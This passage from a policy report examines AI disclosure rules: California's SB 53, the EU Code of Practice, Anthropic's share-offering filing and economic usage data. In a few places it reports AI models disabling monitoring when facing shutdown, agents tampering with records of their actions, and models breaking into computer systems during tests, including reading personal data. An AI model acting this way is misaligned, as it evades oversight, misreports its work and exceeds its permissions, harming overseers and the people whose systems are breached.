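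Evaluators with other backgrounds could broaden outside evaluation. SecureBio has expertise in biology, and Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic, has been attacked by AI agents. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But the developer still decides whom to invite, and none of the evaluators Anthropic has named represents patients, parents or consumers.

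## Disclosure lists written by policymakers: California and the European Union

Unlike an outside evaluator, who needs a developer's invitation, a legislature can require disclosure from many companies at once, as California and the European Union have done. Elected politicians passed the laws, but AI specialists did much of the work of deciding what companies should disclose.

### The California expert report

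In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Newsom wanted rules based on stronger evidence, so he asked three people to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

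The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following June. Its 23 authors, mostly computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, all worked at those three institutions. The draft's 24 reviewers had similar backgrounds. Eight listed a law school as their affiliation, and most of the others listed a university or research institute. None listed a company, trade union, hospital or consumer group.

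The group put a draft online in March 2025 with a comment form and received more than 60 responses. Universities, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. Several respondents wanted more on jobs, education and particular uses of AI, but the group considered these subjects outside the governor's request. The final report also leaves out the environmental effects of data centres. The group knew that the public cared about jobs, because the report cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, with jobs among their concerns.

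Bommasani and colleagues distinguish what a developer should disclose from who should receive it. They argue that in many cases disclosures should go to the public, because citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it. Wide publication also makes it harder for a company to release a lot of information without changing anything. They make exceptions for unfixed security weaknesses and sensitive commercial information, which a company could give to the government or a trusted auditor.

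They recommend more openness in five areas: how companies acquire training data, manage risk, protect their models from theft, and test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They chose these areas partly because companies had scored badly on them in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Rishi Bommasani, a leader of the index, was also a lead writer of the report, so the index helped determine which gaps in disclosure the state government heard about.

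### From the report to SB 53

In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, added disclosure rules to another bill, SB 53. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode, which later helped organise "Pacing the Frontier". In a press release, Encode AI (2025) presented the new provisions as a way to put the expert group's recommendations into law.

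Legislators also borrowed from the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that system cards from Google and OpenAI compared models with thresholds for dangerous abilities. The committee therefore had the bill require developers to disclose such thresholds. It also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently proposed. The exemption went against expert advice from Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small company can build a risky model.

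Wiener changed the bill again in September. He told a hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, according to a transcript from CalMatters. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions to opponents, including these:

- Companies would no longer need annual independent audits from 2030.
- They would no longer have to publish assessments of the risks from internal use.
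- Contractors, such as outside testers, lost the bill's whistleblower protection.
- The revenue threshold for the stricter rules rose to $500 million.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The July version would also have required a developer to publish how much access it had given outside evaluators before a model's release, whether they were independent, and how it had restricted what they could disclose. The final version requires it to publish only the extent of the evaluators' involvement. Under the July wording, readers of a system card could have learned of such restrictions from the company itself.

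Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law written specifically for the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With each new model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a summary of how they assessed each new model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

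"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The definition excludes software that harms patients one at a time in many hospitals, however many it harms in total, and chatbots that harm individual children.

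Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that it "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The law lets a company use its system card as the required report. But a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies might cut back on disclosure to compete.

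Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police if an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. After the September changes, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of what they had done, but lawyers could disagree about whether that was enough.

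New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and the governor later signed an amended version. The legislature's version gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Its definitions of risk were close to California's, so it changed the deadline more than the subjects on the disclosure list.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

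The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets out in general terms what developers of general-purpose models must disclose. A separate Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they are obeying the law.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, organised the drafting of the code and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They included computer scientists, AI governance researchers, law professors and a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, other businesses, universities, civil society and groups representing authors and artists could join the meetings and comment on three drafts. The chairs published the final code on 10 July 2025.

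Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access, while most participants were limited to written comments and brief questions in crowded online meetings. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, since only developers could say whether they could produce a particular piece of information. But the workshops also gave developers more opportunity to argue that a requirement was unworkable, and other participants often lacked the facts to contradict them.

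Civil society groups also objected to the treatment of risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The final code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble California's list. Developers must also consider whether other risks apply, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

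The two systems differ more in who receives the information than in what it covers.

| Information | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer manages severe risks | The public | The AI Office; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Risk assessment of a released model | The public, as a summary | The AI Office; a public summary on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and national authorities |
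| Training data | The public, under a separate law | The public, as a summary |
| Facts that help others build on a model | The public, in basic form | Business customers; the AI Office on request |

The European Union therefore gives officials and business customers more detail, while California more often requires developers to publish information. In the EU, a hospital that builds its own software on a general-purpose model would be entitled to technical documentation about the model, but its patients would not.

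### Risk from internal deployment

Internal deployment is one item that moved from specialists' concerns into both sets of rules. The California report's argument for including it relies largely on experiments by AI companies and safety researchers. In one, OpenAI's model o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases when the test scenario indicated that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that oversight should cover models used inside a company as well as released ones, and compared this with rules on dangerous biological research, which apply whether or not anyone releases a product. They gave internal deployment more emphasis after comments on the draft.

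They did not say exactly what a company should report about it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule set by each developer. The September version instead requires them to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California's public records law does not apply to these summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. The public can still read how a company says it manages the risk.

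The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the office. The risk of theft is a fair reason to protect the reports, and perhaps to leave out details of security weaknesses, but it is a weaker reason to keep even general conclusions from the public. The public also depends heavily on the office's staff to notice a problem, and several people who commented on the expert report had doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise for such work.

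Europe's version is part of a report that developers send to the AI Office. The code requires the report to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing or overseeing other models. Developers must submit the report when they put a model on the European market, so a model used only inside the company may not need one.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither California nor the European Union specifies which facts about internal use a developer should report. They propose a list in four categories:

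1. Capabilities include how an internal model relates to the public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and the share of computing power that goes to running internal models.
2. Usage includes the model's tasks, how long it works without human guidance, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
3. Safety mitigations include how the company monitors the model and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
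4. Governance includes who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for sensitive work such as AI research, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers usually count only models that outsiders cannot use. The broader definition is useful because a model on public sale may also be writing much of its developer's code.

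Charnock and colleagues compare the benefits and risks of disclosure. If a company disclosed that it had moved more of its computing power to internal models, outsiders could infer that it was automating its research, but rivals could learn about its strategy and feel pressure to do the same. Facts about human review would help outsiders judge how far an accident could spread, but might reveal how the company works. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general summaries, delay some facts until after release, and give sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. To limit the burden of testing, companies would report scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

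These precautions are sensible, but they give the public much less information than the regulator gets. Charnock and colleagues concede that no precaution can remove the risk to a company's reputation if regulators dislike what they learn, but argue that the company still gains by finding a problem early. Managers may disagree, especially if they already know about the problem and would rather fix it quietly.

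The list comes from people close to the field. Charnock and colleagues work at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, the training programme that also funded the 2025 interviews on automated AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, make a similar request. They want governments and auditors to receive standard figures on how much of their AI research companies have automated, how fast their AI is improving, how they oversee internal models, and what incidents have occurred.

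Companies can produce such figures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of research and development work its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a nationwide US requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosures would then cover the research that internal models do rather than the risks they pose.

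### Why mandatory disclosure may change little

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how disclosure laws fail. Five of the ten people who wrote it, including Bommasani, had worked on California's report. The paper examines laws on training data, mainly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act, and describes three fallacies.

A specification gap exists when the information a law requires cannot achieve the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether the data include their own medical history cannot tell from a yes. They would need a way to ask about a particular document, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. Researchers might need to see samples or the whole dataset. The law could still help a consumer who wants to avoid any product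 trained on personal information, so its value depends on whom it is meant to help.

The enforcement gap arises because nobody checks whether a disclosure is accurate. Questioning a finished model is a poor way to check its training data. A model can memorise a text without repeating it, and its answers cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Outsiders who suspect that a company used a particular document may be able to test for it, but they cannot easily test whether the company's list is complete. Shen and colleagues compare these disclosures with food labels, which also need inspectors with enough money and authority to check them.

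Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the "impact gap". Research has found that most people consider the many mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful, and that companies exploit loopholes. A disclosure law can therefore improve a company's image more than it helps the public.

Shen and colleagues would keep disclosure but have lawmakers start with its purpose, such as protecting copyright or privacy, and work out the least information that could achieve it. Where even that would reveal too much, they want researchers to develop ways to verify a claim without exposing the data behind it. They also want lawmakers to plan who will check the information and what should happen next. This is harder than adding an item to a list, and some of the verification methods do not exist yet.

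SB 53 is open to similar criticism, though Shen and colleagues were writing about data. A company chooses how to summarise the risk from its internal models, and no independent auditor has to check the summary. A company large enough to face the stricter rules can be fined at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for each violation. But companies still have some reason to be accurate, because the state can punish them for misleading it, and the law protects staff responsible for assessing critical risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

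### What companies now propose

By autumn 2026 several companies were asking for more regulation than California had imposed. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the published positions of five developers. Their findings on disclosure and outside checks include the following:

| Company | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assign evaluators to companies at random; report stolen models within 15 days |
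| OpenAI | Put independent audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports in every state law |
| Google | Have audit firms check each year whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Publish transparency reports every year; notify the government of large training runs |
| Meta | Give the government partly trained models and technical staff; no mention of audits |

Two of these proposals would restore provisions that Wiener removed from SB 53. The July 2025 version included audits and counted the theft of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI complained in 2025 that regulation could stifle innovation. A year later, OpenAI wanted audits in every state. Its change of position weakens the argument that such requirements were unworkable, though auditing firms and standards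 may have improved since then.

The proposals would give companies different amounts of control. An auditor who checks whether Google followed its own process cannot object that the process ignores an important risk. Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a friendly evaluator, which addresses one of the main criticisms of Anthropic's current arrangement with METR. Meta's plan would inform officials during training, but Pielemeier and colleagues found little in it about public reports.

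### Who set the agenda

Policymakers had less influence over the subjects on these lists than over their legal force and who would read the disclosures. The main subjects of SB 53 were already in companies' safety frameworks, researchers' papers or the transparency index, and legislators decided which to make compulsory. SB 53 largely omits two of the expert report's five areas, how developers acquire data and how people use their models. An earlier law covers some of what is missing on data. In the 2024 index, companies were least open about how people use their models, with an average score of 15 per cent. That area includes much of the information needed to study AI's effect on jobs. Lawmakers have taken up job losses in separate bills.

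Some of the same specialists also advised both governments. Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who both contributed to the California report, were vice-chairs for the European code. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another. Both reviewed the California draft. This overlap may explain some of the similarity between the lists. The lists may still be right, because people who know the technology may reach the same conclusion independently, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two unconnected groups had written them.

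A legislature can still give a specialist's list an authority the specialist lacks. Californians can vote out legislators who choose badly, and opponents can state their case on the record at hearings. The bill's supporters included trade unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other groups concerned with children. Their support suggests the list appealed to people outside the AI field, although it contained nothing specifically about children or jobs. These groups may have valued a law on catastrophic risk for its own sake, or hoped it would lead to other laws.

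SB 53 does reserve places for people other than AI specialists in a 14-member group that will plan a public computing centre. Three members come from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The law creates no similar group to decide what companies disclose. Members of the public may report a critical incident, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review their reports. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, but it does not have to consult consumers, patients or parents.

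## What securities lawyers and investors bring out: Anthropic's share offering

Legislators in California and the European Union listed the subjects on which AI developers must report. American securities law relies more on a general test of whether information is material to investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must answer set questions about its business and finances and add anything else that meets the test. Judges and financial regulators developed that test long before frontier AI existed. Anthropic had to apply the test to itself in autumn 2026 because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

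### The legal test of materiality

The US Supreme Court defined material information in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had left out when it asked shareholders to approve a sale of its assets. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because it feared that companies worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

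*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the definition to people buying and selling shares, and dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court ruled that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be for the company as a whole, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be large enough.

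People who study AI risk also weigh probability against magnitude, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council. But risk researchers usually count harm to everyone, whereas a securities lawyer counts harm to the company. Suppose, for example, that a developer faces a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $50 billion, and that the courts would make it pay a tenth of that.

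| Invented example | If the accident happens | Multiplied by the 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm to outsiders | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| The company pays | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Outsiders bear the rest | $45 billion | $900 million |

For a company of Anthropic's size, $100 million is about 0.6 per cent of one quarter's revenue. Its lawyers might still mention the accident, because a sudden bill for $5 billion would hurt. But an investor who looked just at the company's accounts would see only a tenth of the danger. A $300 million safeguard that prevented the accident would benefit society but leave shareholders worse off.

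The result depends heavily on the developer's share of the cost. If a new law made the developer pay half, the figure in its accounts would rise from $100 million to $500 million, and the safeguard would pay for itself. Stricter liability for AI accidents would therefore also increase what investors need to know.

Shareholders also cannot lose more than they paid for their shares. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, further harm to outsiders does not add to shareholders' losses. Insurance might not cover that harm either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may not have "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

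### What Anthropic made public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Reuters had already reported on an early version in September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic filed amendments on 2, 10 and 17 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The public had a little over three weeks to read the filing before trading began, after regulators had already had a draft for almost five months.

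| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | Had it disclosed this before? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier | Partly, as estimates of yearly sales |
| Losses | An operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second | Not in full public accounts |
| Future spending | Commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure | Partly, for individual deals |
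| Risk factors | More than 90 pages of warnings and some past incidents | Mostly, in other documents |
| Safety threshold | AI-accelerated research had met a threshold in the company's safety policy | No separate announcement |

The financial figures come from the first amendment, which Rijo (2026) examined in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Before the filing, Anthropic had mostly announced run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. In September 2025, for example, it gave a figure of more than $5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A private company can choose when to announce such a number and need not publish its costs with it.

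Published accounts can also correct a flattering impression. In late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which leaves out certain costs. Five days later, the amendment confirmed the revenue almost exactly but showed an operating loss. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations.

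A reader still needs some expertise to interpret such accounts. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic profitable despite its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, explaining that the loss arose because the company's rising value made it revalue notes it had issued to investors.

The disclosure of Anthropic's spending commitments is useful to more people than investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the commitments in the October filing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated about $800 billion. Anthropic had left the total blank and supplied it a week later. It had announced some of the deals separately before the filing, including a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud service in November 2025. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anyone who wants to know how easily Anthropic could slow down needs these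 figures, because a company with such bills has a strong reason to keep selling. Safety researchers probably wouldn't have thought to ask for them.

The risk factors contained less news. They took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, another AI developer (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). The most widely quoted sentence was about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Amodei had already signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026).

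Anthropic also described how four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company had already acknowledged break-ins during tests, judging by an earlier headline in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The filing gathered scattered admissions like this into one document with legal force.

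### The safety threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AI development reaches it if one year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. Expecting this doubling is enough, even if Anthropic has not yet observed it. A company can also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, but Anthropic did not think its newest model was close to that.

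Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that in the past it had recognised an acceleration only after the fact.
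- On 10 November, it announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not seem to have met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the system card covered one model and the filing covered the company's research as a whole. But a safety researcher who read only the system card would have missed the more important statement in the filing.

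Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep its account up to date. If it had sold shares while still describing the threshold as something it might meet, buyers could have accused it of misleading them. That may explain why it revised the passage twice in 15 days, far faster than companies usually revise safety documents. It might have published the news anyway, since it had promised in the system card to share more information soon about trends in acceleration.

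Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts were also among the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment. The announcement may be enough for an investor who wants to know whether extra safety work could raise costs, but a legislator deciding whether that work is adequate would need much more information.

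Anthropic also wrote the threshold itself, in a policy it describes as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Securities law can punish the company for misreporting whether it has met the threshold, but cannot require it to choose a sensible one or keep it. The policy includes plans for when the threshold is met, such as recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but will not commit to following them alone.

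### What liability adds

A commentary on The State of AI argues that warnings about extinction had long carried little risk for Anthropic because they helped it stand out as the responsible company. In the filing, managers had to state, under threat of legal liability, what could go wrong. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not cover essays or system cards, lets buyers sue over a materially false or misleading statement in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

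This argument is stronger for facts than for warnings. If Anthropic had understated its commitments by $100 billion, someone could prove it, but a sentence about what AI could do is almost impossible to disprove. A company can also get into trouble for omitting a risk that later comes true, but seldom for including one that never does, so its lawyers have good reason to add warnings and little reason to rank them. The length of the section, which Mills put at 69,800 words against 15,600 for Meta's IPO, may reflect this caution as well as candour. The section is also close to the avalanche of information that the Supreme Court had feared, though few of its subjects are trivial.

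The wording also suggests caution. In the passage on existential risk, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz objected to the passive voice and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound normal. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Nolan, but the passage gives no probability. Elsewhere, Ortutay quotes Anthropic following a warning about safety incidents with the standard phrase that they "could adversely affect our business".

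The cover of the filing carries a notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. SEC staff can ask a company for changes, but after that the law relies mainly on investor lawsuits and SEC enforcement. People harmed by an Anthropic model cannot sue under Section 11 unless they also bought shares.

Many members of the public own shares, and Anthropic reserved up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. But owning shares gives them little influence over the company. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect most of the board, so individual investors who dislike what they read can do little except sell.

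Investors also want different things from the disclosure than citizens do. A week after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) raised this to 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

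Many things influenced that price, so we can't infer from it what buyers thought of the threshold. But some may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Such a fact is legally material whether it attracts investors or puts them off.

### Bringing more AI companies under securities law

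Strauss and colleagues want to use this machinery for the whole AI industry. They published their brief in October 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, and made five proposals:

1. The SEC should issue guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material, such as major outages, widespread errors that a company must put right for customers, or significant changes to safety guardrails.
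2. Listed companies should report material AI incidents promptly under a new heading on Form 8-K, which they use to announce important events between regular reports.
3. Their annual reports should have a section on how they use AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong and which suppliers they depend on.
4. The SEC should prosecute companies that make misleading claims about AI.
5. Congress should make it harder for large companies to raise money from many investors while remaining private.

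The model for the second and third proposals is a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must describe its defences every year. Strauss and colleagues consider the rule a success because companies now report attacks sooner and in more comparable form. They add that strong enforcement helped.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano classified about two thirds of the filings with enough text to assess as positive in tone. Strauss and colleagues do not report checking its classifications, and a company that announces a contract cheerfully is not necessarily hiding anything. But the filings show little sign that companies volunteer bad news about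 AI.

The proposed incident report would probably miss much of what safety researchers want to know, because companies would have to file it only for incidents that meaningfully affect them. Strauss and colleagues give as examples a model that misprices loans and the loss of another company's model that a product depends on. OpenAI would not have had to file when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because it was not a listed company. Even a listed company could have kept quiet if it judged that the break-in had no meaningful effect on its own operations, customers, legal compliance or finances.

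The test from *Basic* also favours large companies, because it measures an event against the whole business. An accident that is material for a start-up may be too small to matter to Google's shareholders. In almost three years, Microsoft made only ten of the filings that Strauss and colleagues collected, and Amazon made fourteen. Partly for this reason, Strauss and colleagues want a compulsory annual section as well as incident reports. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, places its strictest duties on the companies with the most revenue.

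The fifth proposal addresses private companies, which are covered by fraud rules but mostly do not have to publish regular reports under securities law. A company once had to start reporting when it reached 500 shareholders. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not count as wealthy or experienced investors. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and a fund that pools money from many people can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds. They also suggest a cap on private fundraising, for example $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in a single round in March 2025, so a cap at that level would probably have made it publish accounts at least a year and a half earlier than it did.

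OpenAI has also had lawyers working on a share offering, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Until OpenAI lists, outsiders have no comparable document to check Anthropic's account of the industry against. A company that dislikes the disclosure duties that come with listing can stay private for as long as investors will fund it.

In a shorter article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argued that the danger of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in company filings. They wanted companies to report risks from competition for profit, such as products released too early and opaque financing deals. "AI doesn't need a priesthood," they concluded. "It needs a prospectus." A year later, Anthropic's prospectus included both kinds of risk. Its lawyers evidently thought that loss of control could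 matter to a reasonable investor, so the materiality test does not settle this dispute as Strauss and O'Reilly expected.

### Starting from the reader's decision

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, published draft recommendations in 2026 on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The recommendations were still open for comment in September, when Allison-Hope and Wallace defended the thinking behind them in an article. The article is not an independent assessment, because both have ties to the organisation.

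Allison-Hope and Wallace keep the idea of materiality but extend it to readers other than investors. They consider information material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Investors decide where to put money, governments decide on rules, and campaign groups decide which harms to fight. A benchmark score may help an AI researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. A company should therefore start by identifying its readers and the decisions they face, and expect to need several different reports.

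They also want companies to adopt the standards of formal reporting by publishing on a regular schedule, using the same methods each year and covering standard topics so that readers can compare companies. A company that announces its revenue only when the figure is impressive, or changes how it measures a risk from one report to the next, would fail these standards even if every number were true.

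In the invented example, this approach would make the full $50 billion relevant, because a government deciding on safety rules has to consider everyone's losses. It would also give a hospital a claim to a medical model's error rates, even if those errors never affected the developer's profits. Investors may want some of this information too. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite the backlash against data centres, in which public anger and regulation quickly threatened the AI business. But harm affects a company's finances this way only when the people harmed can organise, sue or take their business elsewhere.

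Someone must choose which readers a disclosure should serve and which of their decisions it should inform. Securities law names the investor as the reader and gives investors a right to sue. Under voluntary recommendations, the company chooses whose decisions to serve, and can leave out a hospital without breaking any rule. Legislators could name more readers and give them rights too, but they would then have to define a reasonable patient or a reasonable parent, as the courts had to define a reasonable investor.

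## What economists ask AI developers for

Economists who study AI mostly ask how it affects work, wages and prices. They want to know who uses the models and for which tasks, whether the models replace workers or assist them, and what a finished piece of work costs. They also ask how much more each worker produces and how companies divide their spending between staff and computing. Safety researchers ask first about dangerous abilities and internal models, and may not ask about wages.

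Economists need these facts together. Suppose a firm sells market reports, and its analysts start using AI to write the first drafts.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time per report | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Wages at $40 an hour | $80 | $20 |
| Charge for the AI | None | $5 |
| Total cost per report | $80 | $25 |

Suppose AI cuts the analyst hours needed for each report to a quarter. The firm then needs a quarter of the hours if clients order as many reports as before, but all of them if a lower price leads clients to order four times as many. An economist therefore cannot work out job losses from the number of reports AI drafts. The AI developer knows what its model did and what it charged, while the firm knows the wages, the checking time and the orders.

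### The Anthropic Economic Index

The best-known attempt by a developer to supply its part of this information is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public data on how people use Claude. For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) drew on ordinary chats, Cowork (a tool for longer office tasks), the programming tool Claude Code, and requests sent directly to Anthropic from businesses' own software. Earlier editions each relied on a single week of data, such as 5 to 12 February for the March edition, but Anthropic now samples some conversations every day.

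Anthropic turns a conversation into economic data in roughly four steps:

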